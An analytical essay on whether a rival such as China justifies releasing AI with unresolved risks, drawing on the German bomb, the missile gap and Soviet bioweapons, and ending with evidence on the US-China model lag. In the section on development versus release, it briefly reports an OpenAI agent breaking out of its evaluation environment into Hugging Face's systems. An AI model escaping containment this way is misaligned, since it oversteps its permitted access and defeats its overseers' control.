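# Arguments that a rival or catastrophic threat justifies accepting deployment risks

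## What the argument claims and what must be true for it to work

The threat argument holds that a rival, or a coming catastrophe, makes it acceptable to release a technology whose risks are still unresolved. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the argument plainly in the artificial intelligence strategy he issued on 9 January 2026, telling his department that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (US Department of War, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines alignment as an AI system's tendency to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). An imperfectly aligned system may therefore do things that neither its makers nor its users intended. Hegseth weighs that danger against the danger of falling behind an adversary and judges falling behind to be worse.

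The reasoning is much older than AI. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors that officials in an AI race could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control for similar reasons. Health officials have made a similar argument for vaccines, with an epidemic as the threat. American politicians of both parties now make the argument about AI. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said "America has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which collects such remarks, describes the fear of falling behind as a powerful political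 argument against AI regulation.

The argument is needed only where there is an *unresolved risk*, a known or suspected danger that nobody has ruled out or brought under tested safeguards, because a technology proven safe could be released without appealing to a threat. It proposes accepting that risk in order to reduce the danger from the threat. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, quotes Hegseth describing weapons procurement in the same terms: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Whether the trade is a good one depends on several separate claims, most of which usually go unstated.

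### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. The threat is real and serious.
2. Releasing the technology would reduce the threat.
3. Nothing less risky would reduce it as much.
4. The reduction outweighs the *release risk*, which is the chance and size of the harm that the released technology itself may cause.
5. The actor may impose that risk on the other people who would bear it.

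Therefore the actor may release the technology now, with its risks unresolved.

A woman drives her husband to hospital through red lights because he has chest pain. Her justification fails if the pain is heartburn (premise 1), if the hospital has no emergency department (premise 2), if an ambulance is already turning into their street (premise 3), or if the risk of a crash outweighs the benefit of arriving two minutes sooner (premise 4). Even if she is right on all four counts, she still needs a reason why she may endanger pedestrians who never agreed to share the risk (premise 5). Strong support for one premise does not make up for the failure of another, so even a severe heart attack would not justify running red lights to reach a hospital with no emergency department.

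Premise 1 fails most often through *threat inflation*, the presentation of a danger as greater or more certain than the evidence supports. Premise 3 is the *necessity* condition, that no less harmful course would avert the threat. Read literally, this condition is too easy to satisfy. Suppose immediate release would cut the chance of a disaster by ten percentage points, and release after six months of testing would cut it by nine, at a tenth of the release risk. Premise 3 is then true, since no safer option reduces the threat as much, but waiting is plainly better. The weighing in premise 4 therefore has to compare release with the best available alternative. Comparing it with doing nothing, as advocates of speed tend to, makes release look better than it is. The *break-even risk* in this comparison is the release risk at which releasing and withholding have the same expected loss.

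Public statements of the argument rarely go beyond the threat itself. President Donald Trump posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" on 21 September 2026, according to The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026). That is a claim about the stakes, and it leaves the reader to supply four premises. House Speaker Mike Johnson went a little further the same month, saying that the United States would lose its edge over China if it halted AI development (Reuters, cited in Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). He rejects only one alternative, and his reason for doing so does not rule out others, such as testing requirements, staged access or an agreement with China.

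The same gap appears in more careful versions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the view that a state should race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They find four assumptions under it:

- building AGI soon is technically feasible;
- whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals;
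- a nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who obtains that advantage;
- some other actor is racing already or is likely to.

All of these support premises 1 and 2. None touches the search for safer options, the size of the release risk or the right to impose it. That is why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can grant the whole list for the sake of argument and still reject racing: its dangers, they contend, are much larger than its advocates admit, and cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, would deliver most of the benefits at far less risk. (They go on to dispute the decisive advantage and the racing rival as well.)

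They also separate whether racing serves a state's own interest from whether the state *morally* ought to race, two questions that premise 4 combines. To justify racing by self-interest, a state must show that winning is better for itself. The moral claim is more demanding. On a cosmopolitan view of morality, the state's victory would have to be much better for the world, including for people in countries that had no part in the decision.

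### Threats that react and threats that do not

Hegseth argues from the threat of an adversary, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written on the dangers of AI for many years, argues from disease and ageing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He starts from the 170,000 people who die every day and supposes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could cure most of what kills them. If so, no option is free of risk. Humanity is like a patient with severe heart disease who must choose between an operation that may kill him and a condition that will kill him anyway. Bostrom concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. This conclusion is limited because he counts only the interests of people who already exist. In a note to the online version, he adds that other important factors would have to be considered before anyone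 could say which timeline is best overall.

Heart disease progresses at the same rate whether or not a surgeon has announced an operation. A virus may evolve under pressure from a vaccine, but it does not plan, so an announcement cannot lead it to act sooner. For threats of this kind, an analyst can estimate the harm from waiting using mortality tables or infection rates, and acting on the estimate does not change it.

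A rival's conduct depends partly on what it expects the other side to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and point out that a state can influence whether its opponent races. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear set on a race to superintelligence but may feel compelled to join one if the American story of a race takes hold. In The Conversation, a scholar of international relations and technology goes further and argues that slowing AI in the United States would also slow China's advances.

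Restraint on one side does not necessarily bring restraint on the other. According to Thorbecke, in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Beijing has dismissed some American warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and sees the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, said that Chinese developers may need to speed up to reach the level at which they, too, would feel the risks. The Chinese experts whom Qi quotes think that the American calls to slow down and the American refusals to do so both aim to contain China. Qi writes for the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, so the article is better evidence of the message that Beijing wants to send than of what Chinese planners privately believe. It still shows how the other side can interpret an offer of restraint as hostile.

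When the threat is a rival, premise 1 can't be settled before premise 2, as it can be for a disease, because a release that one side intends as protection may increase the danger from the rival. The advocate therefore has to forecast what the rival will do if the release goes ahead and what it will do if the release does not.

### From development to public release

"Release" can cover four different decisions: to develop a system, use it internally, give it to selected users, or make it public. Bengio and colleagues define *deployment* in their glossary as putting an AI system into operational use and making it available to users in real-world settings, which covers a tool for one office as well as a product for millions. They define *model release* as making a trained model available for others to use, study, modify or integrate into their own systems. The most far-reaching form is the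 release of an *open-weight* model, whose weights (the numerical values learned in training) anyone can download. The developer has no practical way to recall those copies.

An AI system can do harm during development, even if no customer is using it. Thorbecke recounts that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of the environment in which the company was evaluating it and into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. Internal use makes the organisation dependent on the system, and it can also harm outsiders. Hegseth's memo concerns internal use of AI by the department's three million civilian and military personnel, and its projects include AI agents for battle management. If a developer releases a system only to selected users, it can still check who they are, monitor what they do and cut off their access. Public release gives up most of that control and lets the rival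 use the system too. The Conversation cites a September 2026 report in which Anthropic, a US AI developer, described foreign actors, some of them in China, Russia and Iran, using its Claude models in cyber, influence, surveillance and fraud operations.

A reason for one of these decisions therefore doesn't by itself justify the next. If the threat is an enemy army with better AI, the natural response is to build such systems and give them to one's own forces. Selling them to the public needs a further reason, for instance that sales pay for the next system, or that hospitals and banks need the tool to defend themselves. The same is true of an argument that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count among the best for speed. Alignment research may depend on more capable systems, both as objects of study and as research assistants, in which case slower development would improve safety less than it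 seems to. This is a reason to build the systems and let researchers work with them, but not to put them on the market.

Bostrom's argument from disease, one of the boldest for accepting catastrophic risk, still often favors some delay in deployment. For many settings of his model, the best course is to move quickly to AGI capability and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

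### Baselines and leads

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Developers of advanced AI often prefer to speak of *marginal risk*, the amount that a new model adds to the risk already present from existing models and other technologies. This amount depends on the baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers choose different baselines. Total risk can also rise unnoticed if the baseline moves with each release. Suppose that each new model adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster, and that developers accept any increase of up to one point over the previous model. After five models, every release has passed the test, but the yearly chance of a disaster has risen by five points.

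Percentages can also mislead. A 5% rise in heart attack deaths is a far greater harm than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths, because heart attacks kill many more people. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore recommends stating marginal risk as an absolute increase.

The threat argument needs a forward-looking estimate of *baseline risk*, the harm to expect if this actor withholds the technology, including harm from a rival who releases it anyway. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises the serious worry that if companies count competitors' expected systems in the baseline, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to do so. The baseline should still include the rival, since withholding does not prevent harm that someone else will cause regardless. But anyone who counts a rival's release should have to show that it is likely, and that it would remain likely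 if they themselves held back.

How large the baseline looks depends heavily on whether AI could give one side a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom originally defined in 2014 as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". If it can, coming second may be irreversible. If it cannot, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe, losing the race is much less frightening, because the other nations can resist together and may eventually catch up. Whether AI could provide such an advantage is disputed. Some analysts fear that it could find and destroy an enemy's missile submarines, while the political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence.

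An ordinary *lead*, which is much smaller, is the time by which one side's best AI systems are ahead of the other side's. Its value depends on what the leader does with it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who urged the United States in 2024 to compete fiercely, argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", since the leader could use part of it to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed Washington would want to. *Pacing*, the deliberate slowing of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, would use a lead in roughly this way. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for pacing without calling for a halt to training. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that he regards the American lead over China as a limit on how far the democracies can slow down.

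A company that releases a model to stay ahead of a rival may also help that rival catch up. The rival could use *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and those outputs become easier to get as more people are given access to the stronger model.

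## How claims about a dangerous rival are tested and how they go wrong

Governments usually have to judge a rival's weapons before they can see them. Fears about a German atomic bomb and Soviet long-range missiles were not foolish at the start, but both turned out to be greatly overstated. Captured papers later showed how little Germany had done towards a bomb, and satellite photographs showed how few long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. But a government that discounted every warning because of these two cases would have missed the Soviet biological weapons programme.

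### The German atomic bomb

Physicists in Britain and America had good reason to worry about a German atomic bomb in 1939. German scientists had split the uranium atom the year before, and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg, a leader in the field. Many people thought the Germans might be two years ahead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The threat looked worse later, when the Germans quickly rebuilt a Norwegian plant that Allied commandos and bombers had damaged, as HistoryNet recounts. The plant made heavy water, a crucial ingredient for a uranium reactor.

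In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory of the American project, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. The warning suited him, since he wanted his own project to go faster. He had no intelligence about the German work and assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew and were acting on it. He was right about their knowledge. But at about the time he wrote, the Germans were concluding that a bomb would take an immense effort, more than they could spare, and they kept to modest research on reactors.

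The evidence against a German bomb built up slowly. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was not making progress, because Heisenberg's movements were easy to account for and nobody could find the factories a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who directed the American project, replied in January 1944 that he too thought a German bomb unlikely, but could not rule one out while definite possibilities remained. By June, Secretary of War Henry Stimson was describing the race to congressmen in the past tense.

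The Alsos mission was a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies to seize German laboratories, papers and physicists. It reached Strasbourg in November 1944. The German scientists there would not talk, but Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, found a large collection of their papers. He concluded from them that Germany had no atomic bomb and was not likely to have one in a reasonable time. He still wanted more confirmation, and Groves seems to have kept some doubt until the spring of 1945, when the Allies had seized the remaining materials and people.

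Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to the project from Britain, joined only because he believed an Allied bomb was needed to deter Germany. In a 1985 article quoted in *Leaving Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005), he recalled convincing himself that only such a bomb and a threat of retaliation could stop Germany from using one. He never meant anyone to drop it, "not even against the Germans". In *Rotblat Account*, he describes his shock in March 1944, when Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. He gave a milder version in 1989, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, where he remembered Groves calling this one purpose of the project. He also said in that interview that he decided to leave in October 1944, a month before Strasbourg, when James Chadwick, the head of the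 British team, told him of intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined out of fear of Germany, yet they stayed. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let others decide how their work was used. He was describing other people's motives from memory, forty years later. But the evidence that the bomb's purpose changed does not depend on his memory. Scientists had begun it to deter a German bomb, and it became a weapon for use against Japan, which had no bomb. Vannevar Bush, the government's chief organiser of wartime science, had told President Roosevelt in June 1943 that the programme's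 emphasis would shift if the target were Japan.

Fear of Germany justified starting work on the atomic bomb in 1942, when the two countries were in similar positions and the consequences of coming second could have been enormous. By 1944 it was a poor reason to continue. Nobody had agreed beforehand what evidence would count against the fear, and General Groves, who directed the project, wanted a degree of certainty that was possible only after Germany's defeat.

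### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced the first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That November, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they rushed. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961. Americans called the expected shortfall the "missile gap".

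A later forecast, which the agencies approved in February 1960, counted missiles that were on launchers and ready to fire. Bird and Bird's collection of CIA documents and essays, *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, reprints a comparison of that forecast with the launcher count that analysts later established.

| Middle of | Later count | Air Force forecast | Majority forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
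| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

For mid-1961 the Army and Navy forecast about 140 Soviet missiles, while the State Department, the Joint Staff and the Air Force preferred the upper end of the estimate's range. Even the lowest of these numbers was 35 times too high. The U.S. State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, which contains the estimate's conclusions, shows that the agencies disagreed more fundamentally about Soviet aims. Most thought Moscow wanted enough missiles to deter an attack, or to strike first if one seemed imminent. The Air Force thought Moscow wanted "decisive military superiority", and so expected a much larger force in later years. By August 1960 the forecasts for mid-1963 ranged from 200 (Army and Navy) to 700 (Air Force), with the CIA at 400.

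Meanwhile the government had to act. According to Bird and Bird, the Soviet successes led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at the same time. The Air Force spread its bombers over more bases and prepared to keep some of them in the air. President Eisenhower was more sceptical than his critics, because an aide had investigated an earlier "bomber gap" for him and found that it rested on false assumptions about Soviet factories. But he approved more U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union after a sixteen-month pause. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers, which was on its way to photograph suspected missile sites.

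The missile gap became a major issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. Robert McNamara, who took office as defense secretary in January 1961, made closing it his first task. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, he recalls finding within about four weeks that the gap was in America's favour, with roughly 6,000 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 300.

The intelligence agencies did not agree on a much lower figure until September 1961. CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite, had returned usable film in August 1960, and that mission produced more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, told the CIA and the British that the large missile force was a bluff. In the estimate that followed, the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961),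 the agencies put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, while the Air Force still estimated about 50. The satellite photographs showed that there was no widespread deployment. Some accounts also credit them with finding four missiles, but that figure came from later analysis of the whole Soviet programme.

The alarm still had a real basis. The CIA talking paper *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) concedes that the estimates contributed to the crisis but attributes it to the impression made by the Soviet surge in missiles and space flight. The Soviets had been the first to test an ICBM, but they deployed few of that model because it was bulky and its fuel could not stay in the missile for long, and they were already developing better ones. American analysts saw the tests continue and sensibly, but wrongly, inferred that mass deployment would follow.

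### How a threat becomes inflated

Threat inflation begins when facts are scarce. The Soviet Union closed most of its territory to Westerners, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about its weapons. In February 1959 he announced the mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact. American secrecy then kept better information from people who needed it. Senators did not know about the U-2 spy plane, or that the intelligence agencies disagreed. RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, received estimates only from the Air Force. Its strategists tested their conclusions against an attack by 150 or 250 missiles, which seemed modest to people who had read forecasts of 500. They could not have known that by the summer of 1960 the Army and Navy expected about 50 in the following year.

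The people who know the most about a threat may also have something to gain from it. The Air Force wanted missiles and bombers, and a large Soviet force was the best argument for them. Thomas Lanphier, who told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests, worked for Convair, the maker of the Atlas ICBM. An official committee investigated his claim and found nothing to support it; his sources may have counted tests of shorter-range missiles. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* builds a general theory on such incentives, arguing that an expansive foreign policy benefits concentrated groups, which promote themselves by exaggerating threats, while its costs are spread so widely that few people organise against it.

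But self-interest can lead an organization to estimate too low as well as too high, so a motive is a reason to check an estimate but doesn't show which way it is wrong. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so low estimates of the Soviet missile force suited them. Senior officials distrusted their estimates partly for that reason, but those estimates were the closest to the truth.

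Military planners also have a good reason to assume the worst. In *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech on the forces needed to deter a nuclear attack, McNamara said, "Security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case". He is right if the aim is to build a force that survives any plausible attack. Problems arise when people repeat the planning figure as a prediction, or when several pessimistic assumptions compound.

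The bomber gap estimate depended on five assumptions about a Moscow factory. Air Force analysts assumed that it used its floor space efficiently, ran two shifts, would steadily speed up, built bombers in batches of ten and would soon be joined by a second plant. If each assumption had an even chance of being true, independently of the others, all five would hold only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). CIA analysts eventually overturned the estimate by reading the tail numbers in photographs of the aircraft. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never 15 to 19 or 25 to 29, and concluded that the factory was building in batches of five.

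Analysts can also mistake ambition for capability. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, explains where the figure of 500 came from. Intelligence officers assumed that the Soviets meant to attack a long list of American targets, calculated that this would take about 500 bombers, and forecast that the Soviets would build that many. When the bombers failed to appear, Air Force intelligence in effect applied the same figure to ICBMs. The Air Force still reasoned this way after the satellite photographs. In September 1961, it cited the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy as one reason for believing in about 50 launchers. That policy was weak evidence, because an aggressive government with only four launchers would also have good reason to act as though it had more.

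Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, uses the American debate of 2002 and 2003 over invading Iraq to test the classic theory that critics in a democracy's marketplace of ideas expose false claims before the country acts on them. He finds that the Bush administration's claims were greatly exaggerated and in some respects baseless. He concludes that the debate failed to stop them, even though information contradicting them was already available.

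Scholars still disagree about the reason. Krebs and Kaufmann offered competing explanations in *Selling the Market Short* (2005). *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) rejects the two most common explanations, the president's powers and public fear after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and points to the silencing of a majority opposition in early 2002. In a later volume, Trevor Thrall collected four families of explanation: realism, domestic politics, psychology and constructivism, which looks at how shared ideas and language shape what people see as a threat. Publishing more intelligence should help if the main problem was the president's control of it, but would help much less if opponents had the facts and did not dare to use them.

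Freedman (2004) observes in *War in Iraq* that governments have long overstated their case when they want sacrifices from the public, and Iraq was not unusual in this respect. But scholars who draw a theory from Iraq alone will tend to see exaggeration everywhere. If they choose cases because the threat was exaggerated, they cannot use those cases to estimate how often warnings are right.

### Threats that governments missed

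In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing and stockpiling such weapons but had no inspection system. Soviet leaders then secretly expanded their programme. They put much of it in Biopreparat, an organisation that presented itself as a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines and employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at a weapons plant and said so publicly in 1980, but the Soviet explanation was medically possible, and some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible. In 1992 Meselson was able to lead a team to the city, and it found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on a single day. Western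 governments had suspected a violation for years, but by then they had also learned the scale of the Soviet weapons programme, mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The treaty's peaceful promise made Soviet intentions look settled, so an arsenal was easier to overlook. Capability was also hard to see, because the same fermenters can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. Analysts had made the opposite mistake in the missile gap, when they inferred an arsenal from hostile intentions.

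Confidence in one's own side can have the same effect. In 1942 the Germans thought it extremely unlikely that the Americans, or anyone else, would build an atomic bomb. In Kaplan's account, Keith Brewer, the head of American naval intelligence, refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded one. He had worked at the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory during the war and could not believe that another nation had the skill to repeat the achievement. His agency kept estimating that the Soviets had about a fifth as much bomb material as other agencies estimated.

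Rotblat had reasoned much as Brewer did. He thought that if the bomb was taking the Americans so long, Germany could not be about to finish one. He was right, but the effort one country needed to build a weapon is weak evidence about a rival that has more time, stolen designs, or published results.

Analysts can miss a threat or exaggerate one, and correcting one kind of error can encourage the other. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) notes that critics blamed American intelligence for failing to warn of the September 2001 attacks and then for exaggerating the threat from Iraq. The Cato Institute chapter on threat inflation also seeks to explain why reactions to new threats are slow and why old fears outlast the dangers behind them. Its theory of interests suggests one reason, which is that agencies and contractors depend on established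 threats for their budgets, while a new threat may have nobody arguing that it deserves attention.

Failing to find a weapon is stronger evidence that it doesn't exist when the weapon would be hard to hide. CIA analysts calculated that a Soviet force of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of anything like that. In September 1961 American intelligence covered more than half of the territory where Soviet ICBMs were most likely to be. A typical new complex had eight launchers, so 200 launchers would have needed 25 complexes. If these were evenly spread, about half should have been in the area covered, but analysts had identified only three, all under construction, and two more possible ones. That was strong evidence against a large force but weak evidence against one or two hidden sites. Photographs would have proved almost nothing about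 a germ laboratory that looked like a vaccine plant from outside.

### A standard of evidence

Anyone who cites a threat to justify accepting a risk should therefore have to do more than describe the threat. Five requirements would have exposed most of these errors, and a decision-maker can apply them before the truth is known.

1. *Separate capability, intention and timing.* In 1960 every agency accepted that the Soviets were able to build hundreds of ICBMs. They disagreed about whether Moscow wanted to, and they were most badly wrong about when. Timing matters especially for a release decision, because a danger that is three years away leaves time for testing.

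2. *State confidence, and the reasons for it.* In September 1961 the agencies explained both ends of their range. The low figure allowed for a token force at one or two known sites, the high one for complexes they had not found. They also printed the Air Force's dissent and its reasons. Their forecast for mid-1963 was 75 to 125 launchers, and the later count was 91.

3. *Say in advance what would disprove the claim.* A panel of outside experts and officers expected 20 to 30 more Soviet ICBM tests between November 1958 and July 1959. By August 1959 there had been only 15, and the panel gave up the idea of a crash programme. A lack of evidence can't be allowed to count as proof of good concealment every time. Some generals in Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, argued that the Soviets were hiding their missiles in barns and monasteries.

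4. *Have someone without a stake check it.* Such people are hard to find, and the CIA had ambitions of its own in 1960. The next best thing is to make each side show its evidence to the others. The Air Force had a closely held list of suspected missile sites, and an interagency committee, under an Air Force colonel, demanded it. After examining about 95 locations, the committee could confirm only the known test range.

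5. *Set a date for review.* The U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* on Soviet missiles calls its figures for later years "highly tentative" and says that they must be reviewed as new evidence arrives. But a warning of that kind is easily lost once a number reaches a speech or a budget, and a fixed date is harder to ignore. The review should also cover the purpose of the work, which in the case of the atomic bomb had changed from deterring Germany to defeating Japan.

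An honest statement of the missile gap claim in late 1959 might have read: "The Soviets can build ICBMs and probably want several hundred. We think it more likely than not that they will have over 100 on launchers by mid-1961, but we have found no operational sites away from the test range. If we have searched half the likely areas by the end of 1960 and still found none, we will cut the estimate sharply." This would have been less useful in a campaign, but Congress would have known what it was paying to prevent and when to look again. A claim about Chinese AI can take the same form, with models and computer chips in place of launchers.

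Sometimes a decision is due before the evidence can settle whether a threat is real, as in 1942. Decision-makers should then treat the threat as a probability. Groves could defend spending money to guard against a small chance of a German bomb, because the harm would have been immense. But neither he nor anyone who used that chance to justify some other grave risk could reasonably treat it as a certainty.

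## The evidence that China is close behind and racing

Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by months rather than years. China is short of advanced chips, so it is much less clear that it has the resources to overtake. There is also little public evidence that its government is trying to reach AGI first. American politicians who warn about the AI race often treat China being close behind, being able to overtake, and racing to AGI as a single claim.

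### How far behind the models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, it calculated how long ago the leading American model had scored no higher than the best Chinese model did that day, counting scores within one point as equal. This gap averaged seven months up to December 2025. It never fell below four months, and it reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4 from March 2023.

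The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated from its own tests that DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about eight months behind. It used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of problems, in five fields from mathematics to cyberattack, and a statistical method that psychologists developed for human exams. The method gives each model an ability score and each problem a difficulty score. A model's chance of solving a problem depends only on the difference between the two scores, and is one half when they are equal.

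CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them by their results. On the tests that DeepSeek chose, V4 looked only about two months behind. DeepSeek itself estimated a longer lag, roughly three to six months, in a technical paper that the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) quotes.

Later evaluations covered newer models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched a model from the Beijing company Z.ai with earlier American ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* made the same kind of comparison for hacking skills alone. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the independent blogger scaling01 estimated how far the US frontier was ahead of Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced in July 2026.

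| Evaluator | Chinese models | Skills tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best of 2023 to 2025 | General | 7 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | General (Epoch's index) | About 5 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Mostly agent and coding tasks | About 1.5 |

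The gap probably narrowed in 2026. UK AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in cyber capabilities through most of 2025. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so Epoch's figure is a rough proxy for the gap between countries.

Kimi K3's results depend heavily on the choice of test. The figure of one and a half months comes from an index by the firm Artificial Analysis, which gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding problems. scaling01 regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness. Kimi K3 did much worse on harder tasks. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached, on average, step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step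 28.5. In 41 attempts at writing an exploit, it never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so in 20.

Most of these figures count from public release dates, which can understate the American lead. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of its Mythos Preview model from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch's estimate of seven because some evidence suggests that Chinese laboratories release their models sooner than American ones do. The two months are a personal estimate, and outsiders cannot see what Chinese companies hold back either.

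All the figures also measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. Someone deciding on a release needs a forecast of when Chinese models will match today's American ones. Extending past trends, scaling01 expects Chinese models to reach the level of Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after its launch. That forecast depends on an estimated score for Mythos and on the trends continuing.

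The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which puts the performance gap between the top US and Chinese models at 2.7%. This is compatible with a lag of seven months, because the percentage compares scores on a single day and the lag is the time a trailing model takes to match an earlier score. In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on Epoch's index and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, a difference of about 6%. Yet DeepSeek's model had not caught up with OpenAI's o3, which was more than seven months old. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. Adding 100 points to every score would cut the 6% difference to under 4% without changing the lag.

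The percentage gap is even smaller on easy tests. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on a set of mathematics problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on a private software test they scored 44% and 78%. Most people's questions are more like the easy tests. According to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*, users who compared answers from the two countries' best models would find them nearly indistinguishable. A small percentage gap is therefore a poor guide to which country will first have a model that can break into a power grid, though it is a reasonable guide to which model customers will buy.

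### Chips, electricity, people and data

China's main weakness is compute, the processing power of advanced chips. Estimates of the American advantage differ because analysts count different things. ChinaTalk reports a calculation by IFP, an American think tank, that the top US laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. For the two countries as a whole, The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* gives a ratio of seven. The Mint column *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* puts the US share of the world's AI computing power at 75% and China's at 15%, a ratio of five.

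China cannot easily make up the difference through domestic production. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on AI competition between the United States and China, cites a projection that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as the American chip designer Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. IFP calculates that the compute gap alone should put American laboratories about 13 months ahead. The actual lead is smaller, partly because Chinese developers learn from American models.

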